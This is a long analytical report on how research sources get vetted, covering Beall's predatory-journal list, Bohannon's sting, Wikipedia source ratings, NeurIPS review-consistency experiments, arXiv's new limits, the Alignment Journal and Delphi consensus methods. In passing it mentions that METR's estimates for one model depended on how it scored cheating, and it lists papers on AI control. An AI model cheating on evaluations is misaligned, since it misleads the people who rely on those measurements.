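In February 2013 *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, a trade newspaper, reported that a Canadian publisher was threatening to sue Beall, demanding $10,000 and removal from his list. Thirteen days later Beall announced an appeals process. In *Peer-reviewing the Publishers*, Hughes, a member of the appeals board, names the threat as the immediate cause of that process. Beall had planned a board of three but accepted all four people who applied.

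An appeal went through four steps:

1. The publisher emailed Beall to explain why it didn't belong on the list. It could do so once every 60 days.
2. Beall forwarded the appeal to the board, often with complaints he had received about the publisher. The publisher never learned who the board members were.
3. Each member looked into the publisher, mainly through its website, and recommended keeping or removing it.
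4. Beall made the decision.

The board received 19 appeals in just under four years, two of them from the same publisher. The lists had 2,449 entries by the end, so the board looked at the equivalent of less than 1% of them.

Some appeals were easy to reject. One journal called itself American but had no link to the United States beyond its registration in Delaware, and it listed a section editor named Tony Montana, which is the name of the gangster in the film *Scarface*. Another journal promised peer review in three days, and a board member using plagiarism software found copied text in two of its articles.

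Other appeals depended on what "predatory" meant. An African publisher with more than 100 journals answered Beall's criteria at length, and no board member could find a major problem. The members still recommended keeping it on the list because they thought the scholarship was poor. Hughes considered a small Canadian journal low-quality rather than predatory, but the other members voted to reject its appeal. A reader who saw either name on the list would have assumed fraud, which is a different charge from low quality.

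The publisher that appealed twice was registered in Switzerland. An association of open-access publishers had investigated it and found that it met the association's membership conditions, without explaining why. Hughes recommended leaving it on the list "pending further information". In its second appeal the publisher objected that this presumed its guilt, and Hughes came to agree. The publisher's reply also made clear that Beall hadn't shown the board all the relevant documents. This time two board members wanted to accept the appeal, one wanted to reject it, and the fourth proposed removing the publisher from the list but keeping its most troubled journal on it.

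Hughes concluded that the board's judgements could be subjective, though no more so than those of ordinary peer reviewers. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a listed publisher had no equivalent to an author's option of sending a rejected paper to another journal. A split vote among four volunteers could also affect every author in the publisher's journals.

### Bohannon's fake paper

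In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested Beall's blacklist and an approved list, the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ). He wrote a bogus paper about a cancer-fighting chemical from a lichen and sent one version to each of 304 publishers that charged authors fees, choosing the publisher's journal that best suited the topic. According to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), 167 of the publishers were only in the DOAJ, 121 were only on Beall's list and 16 were on both.

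By the time *Science* published the results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be defunct. Of the journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the paper. The acceptance rate was 82% for publishers on Beall's list and 45% for those in the DOAJ.

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, thought the 82% reflected badly on Beall. In *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception Missed Opportunities* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2013), he argued that Beall had falsely accused nearly one publisher in five based on appearances alone, and should wait for evidence of wrongdoing before listing anyone.

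One paper per publisher can't support such an exact figure. A publisher with no real peer review might still reject one bad paper in ten, for instance because an editor happens to read it. If so, and if honest publishers always rejected such papers, an acceptance rate of 82% would mean that about 9% of the publishers on the list were honest, half of Davis's figure. If the dishonest publishers instead accepted everything, and honest ones accepted a bad paper 45% of the time, like the publishers in the DOAJ, about a third of the list would be honest. The test also covered only peer review, whereas Beall's criteria included hidden fees and false addresses.

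Davis's call for evidence holds up better than the number. Accepting a nonsense paper is a specific act that anyone can verify, and the publisher can respond by explaining what went wrong. An accusation that a publisher looks suspicious is harder to verify or answer.

Other critics complained that Bohannon had left out subscription journals, so nobody could tell whether open-access journals were worse. Bohannon replied that subscription journals often take months to answer. Leaving them out matters for judging open access, but not for comparing the two lists. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting an Interview with John Bohannon* (2013), he pointed out that the high acceptance rate would have been unsurprising if nearly all the acceptances had come from Beall's list. They hadn't, and the approved list did badly.

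A stricter approved list did much better. Web of Science is a commercial index that selects the journals it covers. A commenter who appeared to work there compared its contents with Bohannon's results and found that it included 3 of the journals that accepted the paper and 36 of those that rejected it, so only 8% of its journals in the test failed. Anyone who trusted only indexed journals would have avoided almost all those that failed, but would also have ignored 62 of the 98 that passed.

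Approved lists also certify only what their conditions cover. The DOAJ gives some journals a seal for good practice. Laine and Winker list the seal's seven conditions, which concern permanent links, data about articles, archiving, licences, reuse, deposit policies and copyright. None concerns whether reviewers read the papers properly. When Bohannon published, the DOAJ was already drafting stricter rules for entry, which did address peer review.

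Beall also objected that if an employer gives equal credit for every journal on an approved list, authors in a hurry will look for the one that accepts papers most easily. A company that had to choose its safety auditor from an approved list would have a similar reason to pick the most lenient one.

### The OMICS judgment and the end of the list

OMICS, a large publisher based in India, was on Beall's list by May 2013, when it threatened to sue him for $1 billion. It never used the appeals process. In August 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, charged OMICS with deceiving researchers. According to Hughes, the FTC alleged that OMICS made false statements about its journals (including their peer review and editorial boards), misrepresented its conferences, and failed to disclose fees properly.

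In March 2019 a federal court in Nevada ruled for the FTC without a full trial and ordered OMICS, its affiliated companies and its owner to pay about $50.1 million. An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2020.

The court reached its decision almost six years after OMICS threatened Beall. The strongest point in the list's favour is that researchers who consulted it in the meantime could have avoided losing money and papers to OMICS. Unlike a librarian, the court could weigh evidence under oath, hear the publisher's defence and order payment. It confirmed that Beall was right about one large publisher, but its judgment is little evidence about the thousands of other names on the lists, many of which nobody examined so closely.

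Beall took down his blog, and the list with it, in January 2017. He wrote later that year that he had faced intense pressure from his university and feared for his job. Publishers had emailed complaints about him to university officials for years, and he thought some hoped the officials would silence him just to stop the emails. Laine and Winker, writing at about the same time, called the reasons for the closure unclear.

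Anyone can still find old copies of the list on the Internet Archive. They omit publishers that started later and still include any that have since reformed. Laine and Winker advise against using a journal's past appearance on the list as the only test of whether it is legitimate.

### Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors also rate sources, but they record how they reached each rating. Their list covers news outlets, websites and other publications whose reliability editors have repeatedly argued about. Most are rated "generally reliable", "no consensus" or "generally unreliable". A lower rating, "deprecated", is for sources that editors should hardly ever cite.

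A Wikipedia editor who doubts a source starts a discussion on a public noticeboard, and others reply with evidence, such as fabricated quotations or a record of prompt corrections. A formal discussion usually stays open for about a month. Someone who took no part in it then writes a verdict based on the strength of the arguments under Wikipedia's policies, not on a vote count. A source normally needs one formal discussion or at least two substantial informal ones before editors add it to the list.

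Each entry summarises the verdict on a source and links to the discussions behind it, so a reader who disagrees can see which evidence persuaded people. Editors can start a new discussion when a source has improved or declined. They also flag entries that have had no in-depth discussion for several years, since those ratings may be out of date.

Editors can rate parts of a source separately. They treat articles by staff of the business magazine *Forbes* as generally reliable, but not articles by its outside contributors, which get much less editing. AI evaluators would need the same treatment. METR, for example, publishes both main research reports and unpolished notes, and a single rating would be wrong about at least one of them.

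Publishing the discussions doesn't prevent disputes. In 2017 Wikipedia editors decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, was generally unreliable, and the newspaper called the decision a politically motivated attempt to stifle the free press. Outsiders can test that accusation by reading the discussion. They may still object that a few dozen self-selected volunteers with time to argue made the decision for millions of readers. Wikipedia's method makes a biased rating easier to find and correct, but it can't guarantee that the people who take part are a fair sample.

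The method also takes a lot of labour. It works for Wikipedia because thousands of people edit the site and need to settle the same arguments about the same newspapers. Far fewer people could judge whether an evaluator's hacking tests are sound, and many of them work for an evaluator or a developer.

### Lists and ratings of AI safety sources

Nobody appears to have published a true blacklist of AI evaluators, though an obscure one would be easy to miss and private ones may well exist. People have published critical reviews of organisations, essays against evaluation as a whole, and lists of recommended papers.

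Reviews of AI safety organisations come closest to such a list. In 2023 a series of posts criticising large AI safety organisations appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The two main authors stayed anonymous, but one was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other had no technical background but knew the movement.

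They gave two reasons for writing. First, people new to AI safety tend to apply to the best-known organisations, and fame depends on funding and press coverage as well as research quality. Second, most criticism of these organisations happened in conversations that junior people never heard. They therefore chose organisations that received more than $10 million a year and had had little outside evaluation. METR would probably meet the funding threshold today.

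The authors compared each organisation's output with strong existing research and with academic standards of rigour. They used published work, interviews, news articles, private conversations and their own observations. Before publishing, they sent drafts for comment to the organisation under review and to researchers who might disagree. Afterwards, they answered critics below the posts and logged every substantive change.

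An organisation in one of these reviews could therefore see the criticisms of it and reply before they were published, an opportunity that publishers on Beall's list often lacked. Unlike a list of names, the reviews also had room for praise and detail.

The authors' anonymity is harder to defend. They said signing their names would be professionally unwise, which is believable in a small field where the organisations they criticised are also potential employers. But readers couldn't tell whether an author had once worked for one of those organisations or for a competitor. The authors warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. They also admitted that some of their opinions rested on personal trust, and that they often couldn't cite first-hand knowledge without revealing who they were.

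An anonymous review is useful when readers can check its claims. If the reviewer says that a paper has no control group, readers can look at the paper without knowing who the reviewer is. If the reviewer says that former staff describe the managers as careless, readers have to trust whoever collected the stories, so an anonymous report is weak evidence.

One dispute concerned Conjecture, an AI safety company. Commenters thought the authors had judged it too early, because it was pursuing a "hits-based" strategy, in which most projects fail and a rare success makes up for them. The authors replied that $10 million pays for 33 years of one person's work at $300,000 a year, enough to try many approaches. If none had worked, they would count that as strong evidence against the organisation.

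Their arithmetic is right, but their conclusion is too strong. Suppose a serious attempt takes three person-years and has a 5% chance of success. Thirty-three person-years would then allow 11 attempts, which would all fail with probability 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. So a good organisation would more often than not have no successes. They also made a better argument, that capable researchers usually fail in informative ways. Even if an organisation has been unlucky, readers can check whether it has published clear negative results.

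Even the authors' examples of excellent research caused disagreement. They praised *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a well-known theoretical work, for making a confused idea clearer. One commenter thought it left most readers more confused than before, and another replied that confusion can be a sign of progress. If people in the field can't agree on which work is good, a ranking of organisations will depend heavily on who makes it.

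Lists of recommended papers have the same difficulty, although they do less harm to anyone left out. Apollo Research's *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* collects papers that the company's evaluation team found important, and the team describes the choices as personal opinions. One of its favourites is a study by Phuong and colleagues of dangerous capabilities in leading models. The list helps a newcomer decide what to read first. But Apollo is an evaluator with its own methods and interests, and a paper may be missing only because the team hadn't read it.

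A researcher who posted a list of favourite AI safety papers from 2024 acknowledged that it was biased by personal taste and by which authors had found time to argue for their work. A critic replied that almost all such papers made basically no progress towards aligning AI much smarter than humans, though many had some value as propaganda. The two disagreed about which problems matter. A paper can be careful and correct about a question the critic thinks is unimportant, so readers can't use either opinion to judge whether its results are reliable.

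Much of the public criticism of evaluators is also about strategy. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* names Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AISI as the most notable organisations in the field, and argues that evaluations have ended up helping AI companies. If so, that might be a good reason not to fund evaluators or work for them, but their measurements could still be accurate. A blacklist that mixed complaints about strategy with complaints about accuracy would repeat the confusion over "predatory", a word some of Beall's board applied to journals they merely thought were bad.

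Another forum post suggested a quicker check for engineers choosing where to work, which is to read the upvoted critical comments on two or three of the latest LessWrong posts about an organisation. This takes minutes and often brings up an objection that a newcomer would have missed. But votes also measure popularity within one community. A commenter objected to judging organisations by LessWrong's consensus alone, and the author added this objection to the post.

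A blacklist would probably be of little use for well-known evaluators, because there are few of them, their work varies widely in quality, and their critics mostly dispute particular methods. It might work better for sources that repeatedly publish untraceable claims, as Blockchain.News did with the 94% figure. An entry that set out the contradictions between its articles, with links and a date, would let later readers dismiss the figure quickly. It would help less if the figure reappeared under a new name, which an anonymous account can easily adopt.

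Some people in the field are now trying to agree on good practice instead of naming bad sources. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a new initiative, Evals-consensus, that aims to build agreement on how to carry out evaluations. In June the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up his item "Who Evals The Evals" in *AI #174* as "the quest for eval consensus".

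## Peer review as the test of what to believe

Peer reviewers judge one paper at a time, whereas a list has a single rating for each source, which readers apply to everything that source publishes. Two or more specialists who had no part in the work read the whole paper, including the methods section that most readers skip, and send the authors their objections. The authors must correct the paper or explain why an objection is mistaken, and an editor or committee then decides whether to publish it.

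Relying on peer review helps readers who can't tell a good scaffold from a bad one, because someone who can has already looked at the paper. It also depends less on one person's taste than Beall's list did, since authors have to satisfy several people they didn't choose. Peer review improves some papers before any reviewer sees them, because a researcher who expects to be asked about a missing control has a reason to run one.

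### Review at a conference, a journal and a forum

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious. Cortes and Lawrence, its programme chairs in 2014, describe how it chose papers that year in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). At least three reviewers scored each paper, and its authors could reply. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, then settled the decision with the programme chairs by video call. Researchers can submit a rejected paper to the next conference, where new reviewers usually start afresh.

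Journals allow more back-and-forth. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, an essay by a former associate editor of the journal *Security Studies*, describes a typical review process. The editor-in-chief first rejects unsuitable manuscripts without sending them to reviewers (desk rejection). One of seven associate editors then finds reviewers for each remaining paper, reads their reports, and usually rejects the paper but sometimes asks for changes. Successful papers go through one or two rounds of revision. The reports sometimes contradict each other, so the decision depends a good deal on the editor's judgement.

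Research forums publish work first and review it afterwards. The founders of the Alignment Forum, a site for research on aligning AI, thought this would be faster and more thorough than a conference or journal, according to a passage quoted in Pablo's (2022) encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum. On LessWrong, its sister site, members vote posts up or down, and votes from members with a higher score on the site count for more. Once a year, members also review posts that are at least a year old and vote on which have held up.

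The delay is useful because by then reviewers can see whether a prediction came true and whether anyone built on the work. Some authors also use the review to admit they were partly wrong. But nobody assigns the reviewers, and some assess their own posts or a colleague's. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new publication for research on aligning AI, complain that forums often lack deep expert review except on the most popular work.

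### How often two committees agree

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how far a decision depends on who happens to read the paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and had both judge about a tenth of the submissions separately. The 166 papers that completed the process fared as follows:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
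|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have disagreed on 37.5%, and NeurIPS calculated that the real committees disagreed 31% less often than that. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the exact acceptance rates in the table, is about 0.33, compared with 0.835 for the two human graders in the study that Caban cites. Some gap is to be expected, because marking an answer right or wrong is easier than deciding whether a paper deserves a place at a conference.

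In the table, Committee 2 accepted 51% of the papers that Committee 1 accepted and 18% of the papers that Committee 1 rejected. Papers accepted by the first committee were therefore nearly three times as likely as rejected ones to be accepted by the second, but rerunning the review process would still have replaced about half of the conference programme.

In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, and 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. NeurIPS had grown about fivefold since 2014, apparently without its decisions becoming more arbitrary. The organisers' analysis, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), suggests that accepting a smaller share of papers would make decisions more arbitrary.

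Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to individual opinion. They split about 6,000 review scores from 2014 into three parts: one shared by a paper's reviewers, one due to each reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and one specific to a single reviewer's view of a single paper. After they removed the harshness, the shared and specific parts had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation was opinion that the paper's other reviewers didn't share. The scores covered novelty as well as rigour, and people can reasonably disagree about what is novel.

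Neither experiment measured how often reviewers catch a false result, which is what someone deciding what to believe needs to know. The results don't mean that half of the accepted papers were wrong, because a committee may reject a sound paper that it finds dull. Agreement between committees wouldn't show that their choices were sound either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Bohannon's fake paper tested more directly whether reviewers catch errors, but it tested only journals that charge authors, and its errors were meant to be obvious.

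Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure how influential a paper is, not whether it is correct.

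Authors can also take advantage of the disagreement by resubmitting. If a rejected paper has an 18% chance of acceptance by each new committee, the rate in the 2014 table, then the chance that at least one of four more committees accepts it is 1 − 0.82⁴, or about 55%. This estimate is too high for the worst papers, which every committee would probably reject. But readers who are told that a paper is peer-reviewed don't usually learn how many committees rejected it first.

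### AI-written papers and reviews

Both experiments took place before chatbots could write a passable paper or review. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, June 2026) relays reports that ACL, a set of conferences on language technology, received more than 17,000 papers in its latest submission round, up from about 10,000 in the previous one, and that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* was receiving 500 papers every 19 days instead of every 60. These figures are second-hand, but they fit what editors elsewhere describe. At *Security Studies*, submissions rose to two or three times their usual level, many of them about computer science, which has little to do with the journal, and the desk rejection rate rose to 75%. The former editor found these papers easy to spot and was more worried about competent ones.

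As the number of papers grows, reviewers have less time for each one. Jessica adds that as decisions become more erratic, authors have more reason to submit sloppy work and hope it is accepted by chance.

Reviewers use AI too. The best-known estimate comes from Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. In November 2025 it estimated that about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. The estimate depends on how often the software mistakes human writing for AI writing. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written reviews and caught every AI-written one, the true share would be about 17%. The estimate doesn't show whether the people who submitted the AI-written reviews had read the papers.

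In January 2026, GPTZero, a competitor of Pangram, reported finding at least 100 invented references in about 50 of more than 4,800 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The company profits from concern about AI-written text, but anyone can check this result by searching for the references. About 1% of these papers therefore cited work that doesn't exist, and their reviewers either missed it or didn't look. The experiments in those papers may still be sound.

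The problem extends beyond machine learning. ChatAI, a news site, reports that a study in *The Lancet* found fake references in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 and one of every 277 from the first weeks of 2026.

AI can also help reviewers. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in Peer Review* mentions that ICLR has used AI to suggest how reviewers could improve their reviews. This differs from having AI write the whole review, but a reader of the published paper usually can't tell which happened.

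### What arXiv checks

Most AI preprints appear on arXiv, a free online archive. Its volunteer moderators, who have advanced degrees in their subjects, check that a submission is on topic, in the right category and recognisably scholarly. They can turn away plagiarised or unoriginal work. They don't send papers to reviewers or give authors feedback, and arXiv states that moderation is not peer review. A paper's appearance on arXiv is therefore almost no evidence that its results are correct.

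On 31 October 2025, arXiv tightened its moderation of computer science papers. Singh (2025) reports that it would now post review articles, which survey a field, and position papers, which argue for a view, only with proof that a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted either type, but moderators could let them through. The change did not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology. A new survey of AI safety in arXiv's computer science section should therefore have passed peer review, but a paper reporting a new experiment may not have.

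In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI text in a paper. Maruccia (2026) gives the example of a chatbot's offer to make further changes. Moderators have to document the evidence, and authors can appeal. After the year, a banned author has to publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before returning, so arXiv again relies on outside reviewers for checks its moderators can't do.

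The broadest change came on 1 October 2026, when arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026) explains arXiv's reasons in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, the time needed to write a paper limited how many one person could submit, and moderators had to restrain only a few people. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two years to nearly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. Those papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

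Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. The Insider (2026) reports that a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so a team of five could still submit ten papers a month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the outlet's readers that a limit might still work because a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

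Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, and roughly the usual pace, since doubling in two years means growing about 3% a month. One month is too short to judge the author cap. If the aim is to spare moderators, the number of support tickets and the share of papers from the heaviest submitters would be better measures than total submissions.

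Avasthi (2026), a researcher, objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare. Avasthi argues that people who work with AI tools can now go from a question to a result in days, while still choosing the questions and judging the answers themselves. The objection has some force for a productive researcher who works alone, but less for readers, who gain little from a third paper in a month if nobody has time to check the first two.

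### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to build better peer review for AI safety from scratch. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it was open for submissions. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment. The editors usually recruit another researcher to run each paper's review, and the full board hears appeals. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson, take no part in decisions on papers, though one may agree to hear complaints against the editors.

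Charitable funds devoted to AI safety paid for the journal's first year. In reply to a question below the first announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, one of the organisers thought that the risk of bias from taking AI companies' money would outweigh the benefit. But some of the people involved have ties to such companies. One senior editor, Benjamin Van Roy, leads a team at Google DeepMind, so the journal will need firm rules on who may handle a paper about a DeepMind model.

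Payment is the most unusual feature. The base rate suggested in plans from April 2026 was $100 per review plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week they finished early, against a four-week deadline. A reviewer who spent three weeks on an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600. An excellent review in two weeks would earn $1,200, plus $300 if the reviewer also wrote the public summary. The organisers acknowledged that editors might favour their friends when judging quality. They also noted that most staff of government bodies such as AISI couldn't accept the money, although they could have it sent to a charity. That is awkward because AISI employs some of the people best qualified to review a paper on testing.

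Every published paper comes with a summary of the review for readers, normally written by a reviewer. The organisers tested this on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, telling reviewers to describe specific weaknesses instead of calling a paper weak. In one summary, Rif A. Saurous explained that a paper on how general abilities emerge as AI models grow was purely a model of how capacity is allocated, in which nothing learns, and that its practical implications were unclear. A summary like this is much more useful to a non-specialist than knowing only that the paper was accepted.

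Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but under the April plans they could withdraw the paper if they couldn't agree with the reviewers and editors on the wording. Some of the most damaging summaries might therefore never appear. The journal also summarises only papers it accepts, so readers won't learn what was wrong with the others.

The larger limitation is the Alignment Journal's narrow scope. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were removed from the paper, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models, but they decline without review any capability or propensity evaluation that lacks a theoretical advance, and any paper that mainly presents a benchmark. The journal is also currently unlikely to review work on governance. METR's time-horizon estimates and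 most system cards would fall outside its scope, and *ImpossibleBench* probably would too.

The Alignment Journal had not published anything by the time it opened. On 22 October its website listed four papers under review, which together had three of the nine reviewers they needed. The papers covered using panels of reviewing agents to control AI agents, the dangers of optimising for a slightly wrong goal, whether capable agents must contain a model of their world, and the limits of proposed ways to control superintelligent AI.

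### Whether reviewers check the conclusion

Kinne thinks machine-learning reviewers check the mathematics but overlook whether the conclusion follows. The example is Anthropic's "hot mess" paper on scattered errors, which ICLR accepted for its 2026 conference.

The paper's method splits a model's error into two parts. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10 and a model attempts it four times. If it answers 14 every time, its error is all bias, meaning it is consistently wrong in one direction. If it answers 6, 14, 6 and 14, its average answer is correct and its error is all variance, or scatter. The average squared error is 16 in both cases. The researchers based their prediction of industrial accidents on their finding that scatter makes up a larger share of the error on harder tasks.

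Kinne argues that publication gave this conclusion undeserved authority, because reviewers at such conferences check whether the calculations are right, not whether they support the concepts built on them. Officials who never read the paper may then cite it.

Kinne is right that the prediction goes further than the data. The case against the reviewers is weaker, because Kinne doesn't quote any of their reports. ICLR posts its reviews online, so a critic could check whether a reviewer challenged the prediction and how the authors replied. A reviewer may well have objected and an area chair accepted the paper anyway, perhaps because the measurements were worth publishing. That would be a different kind of failure and need a different remedy.

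Kinne also overstates what the method misses. The article says that the researchers measured whether answers were consistent with one another, not whether they matched reality, but bias is the distance from the right answer. Kinne's main worry is "epistemic drift", in which a model stays consistent while its answers move steadily away from the truth. If testers had up-to-date correct answers and repeated the test each month, drift would show up as growing bias. Kinne's objection is sound only where nobody knows the right answer.

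The article's comparison with medicine adds little. Kinne cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. That figure is a share of recalls, not of devices, and regulatory clearance isn't peer review.

The general concern is still reasonable, because conference reviewers are mostly machine-learning researchers, and few of them know how a regulator would use a forecast about industrial accidents. Acceptance is therefore better evidence for a paper's measurements than for its predictions about policy. The Alignment Journal tells authors to put serious caveats somewhere prominent, such as the abstract, and doing so might have helped here.

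### Reviewing before the next model appears

Peer review often takes months, while SecureBio had four days to test Astra before its release. By the time reviewers have approved an evaluation, the developer may have replaced the model. The Unjournal (2026), which commissions public evaluations of research, writes in notes on its own plans that reviewers are scarce and that AI research may matter for only a short time.

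Delay matters less when reviewers check methods than when they check scores. A reviewer who discovers in September that a benchmark's grader is unreliable can't help anyone who chose a model in May, but can still help every developer who uses the benchmark afterwards. The proposals for faster review are meant for people who can't wait, such as an official who has to decide this week about a new model.

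The founders of the Alignment Journal hope eventually to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month. They also plan to give reviewers reports from specialised AI tools, one of which takes about half an hour and costs $30 to $50 per paper. They will probably withhold the AI reports until reviewers have posted their own reviews, so that the reports don't influence the reviewers' first impressions.

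Another set of notes from The Unjournal contains further suggestions. Lorenzo Pacchiardi proposes reserving reviewers' time before a paper is chosen, and asking them for an hour's work on one decisive point instead of a full report. David Manheim would extend quick review to model cards and technical reports, which journals and conferences don't normally handle.

An hour of review can be enough if it focuses on a well-chosen point. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating, and a reviewer could have asked about that alone. A reporting checklist would help reviewers find such points quickly. But the developer could steer the reviewer away from the weakest part of the report if it chose the point itself.

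## Criteria agreed by many experts

Experts agree on consensus criteria and publish them before anyone knows which reports will pass. Because outsiders have already decided what every report must contain, a developer has less room to steer a reviewer away from the weakest part of its report.

Readers can then apply criteria they couldn't have written themselves. Someone who has never run a test can still check whether a report says how many questions the test had. A developer accused of leaving out the number can point to the page where it appears, or argue that the criterion is bad. Publishers on Beall's list had no specific charge like this to answer. The experts can also revise one criterion when testing methods change, without changing the rest.

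A group is less likely than one person to mistake its own tastes for good practice. A biologist, a regulator and a company's tester will probably notice different omissions. This advantage depends on who takes part and whether they feel free to disagree.

### How a group reaches agreement

Committees sometimes agree only because a senior member spoke first. The Delphi method tries to prevent this by collecting opinions separately:

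1. The organisers draft a list of statements, often from published research, and invite people with different kinds of expertise.
2. Each participant rates every statement anonymously and can add comments.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the ratings, set aside the statements that have reached agreement and reword any that confused people.
4. Participants rate the remaining statements again, now knowing what the group thought.

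The organisers also choose a threshold for agreement. In *Defining predatory journals and responding to the threat they pose*, Cukier, Lalu and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). They accepted a statement if at least 80% of people gave it 7 or more, and rejected it if at least 80% gave it 3 or less.

Anonymity protects people who disagree with a famous colleague, but showing them the group's average still pressures them to move towards it. A published record of dissent helps readers tell real agreement from people giving in out of fatigue. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) handles disagreement. IPCC authors discuss a question repeatedly instead of voting. If they still disagree, the report sets out the competing interpretations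 and attaches the dissenters' comments.

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) contrasts how two standards bodies reach agreement. The International Organization for Standardization has strict voting rules, while the Internet Engineering Task Force settles for "rough consensus".

### CONSORT and the reporting of medical trials

Readers of medical trials once had much the same trouble as readers of system cards, because many published reports didn't mention whether the trial had used a safeguard called allocation concealment. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment. Allocation concealment keeps the doctor enrolling patients from finding out which treatment the next one will get. A doctor who knows may steer healthier patients towards the new drug and make it look better than it is.

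CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should disclose. A group that included trial researchers and journal editors first published it in 1996, and later groups have revised it three times, most recently in 2025. For that revision, 317 people took part in a three-round Delphi survey, and 30 experts then met to discuss the results.

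In 2012, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of whether CONSORT had improved trial reports. Their review, for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was for allocation concealment, which 45% of trial reports in endorsing journals described adequately, compared with 22% in other journals.

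This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that CONSORT helped. Careful journals may have been more likely to endorse the checklist and would have published better reports anyway, and few of the studies adjusted for such differences. Even in endorsing journals, more than half of the trials did not adequately report allocation concealment.

### The 2019 definition of a predatory journal

By 2019 there were more than 90 checklists for spotting predatory journals. *Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey, 2019) reports that only three drew on research evidence. It compares the confusion with an earlier one over aortic aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's largest artery. Doctors had three definitions, and estimates of how common aneurysms were varied fourfold depending on the definition used. Studies of predatory journals could also disagree because they use different definitions.

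Cukier and colleagues ran the Delphi survey used to develop a new definition. They invited 45 people, including researchers, funders, editors, publishers and two patients. Of these, 35 responded to the first online round and 32 to the second. In April 2019, 43 people from ten countries met in Ottawa for two days to discuss and vote on the remaining questions. Delphi surveys usually take place entirely in writing, but at this meeting participants could watch the results of each vote come in.

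The group reached the 80% threshold on 18 of 33 items. Seven of the 18 had exactly 80% support (28 of 35 people in six cases and 24 of 30 in the other), so each would have missed the threshold in that round with one vote fewer. Which items passed was partly luck. If three-quarters of all suitable experts supported an item, a random group of 35 would still reach 80% about one time in three.

How the organisers framed a question could also affect the result. One question was about journals not belonging to the Committee on Publication Ethics, an association that sets standards for publishers. Participants agreed that this was very important in identifying predatory journals when the organisers listed it among research findings, but not when they listed it among common warning signs. Even honest journals can't join the committee in their first year.

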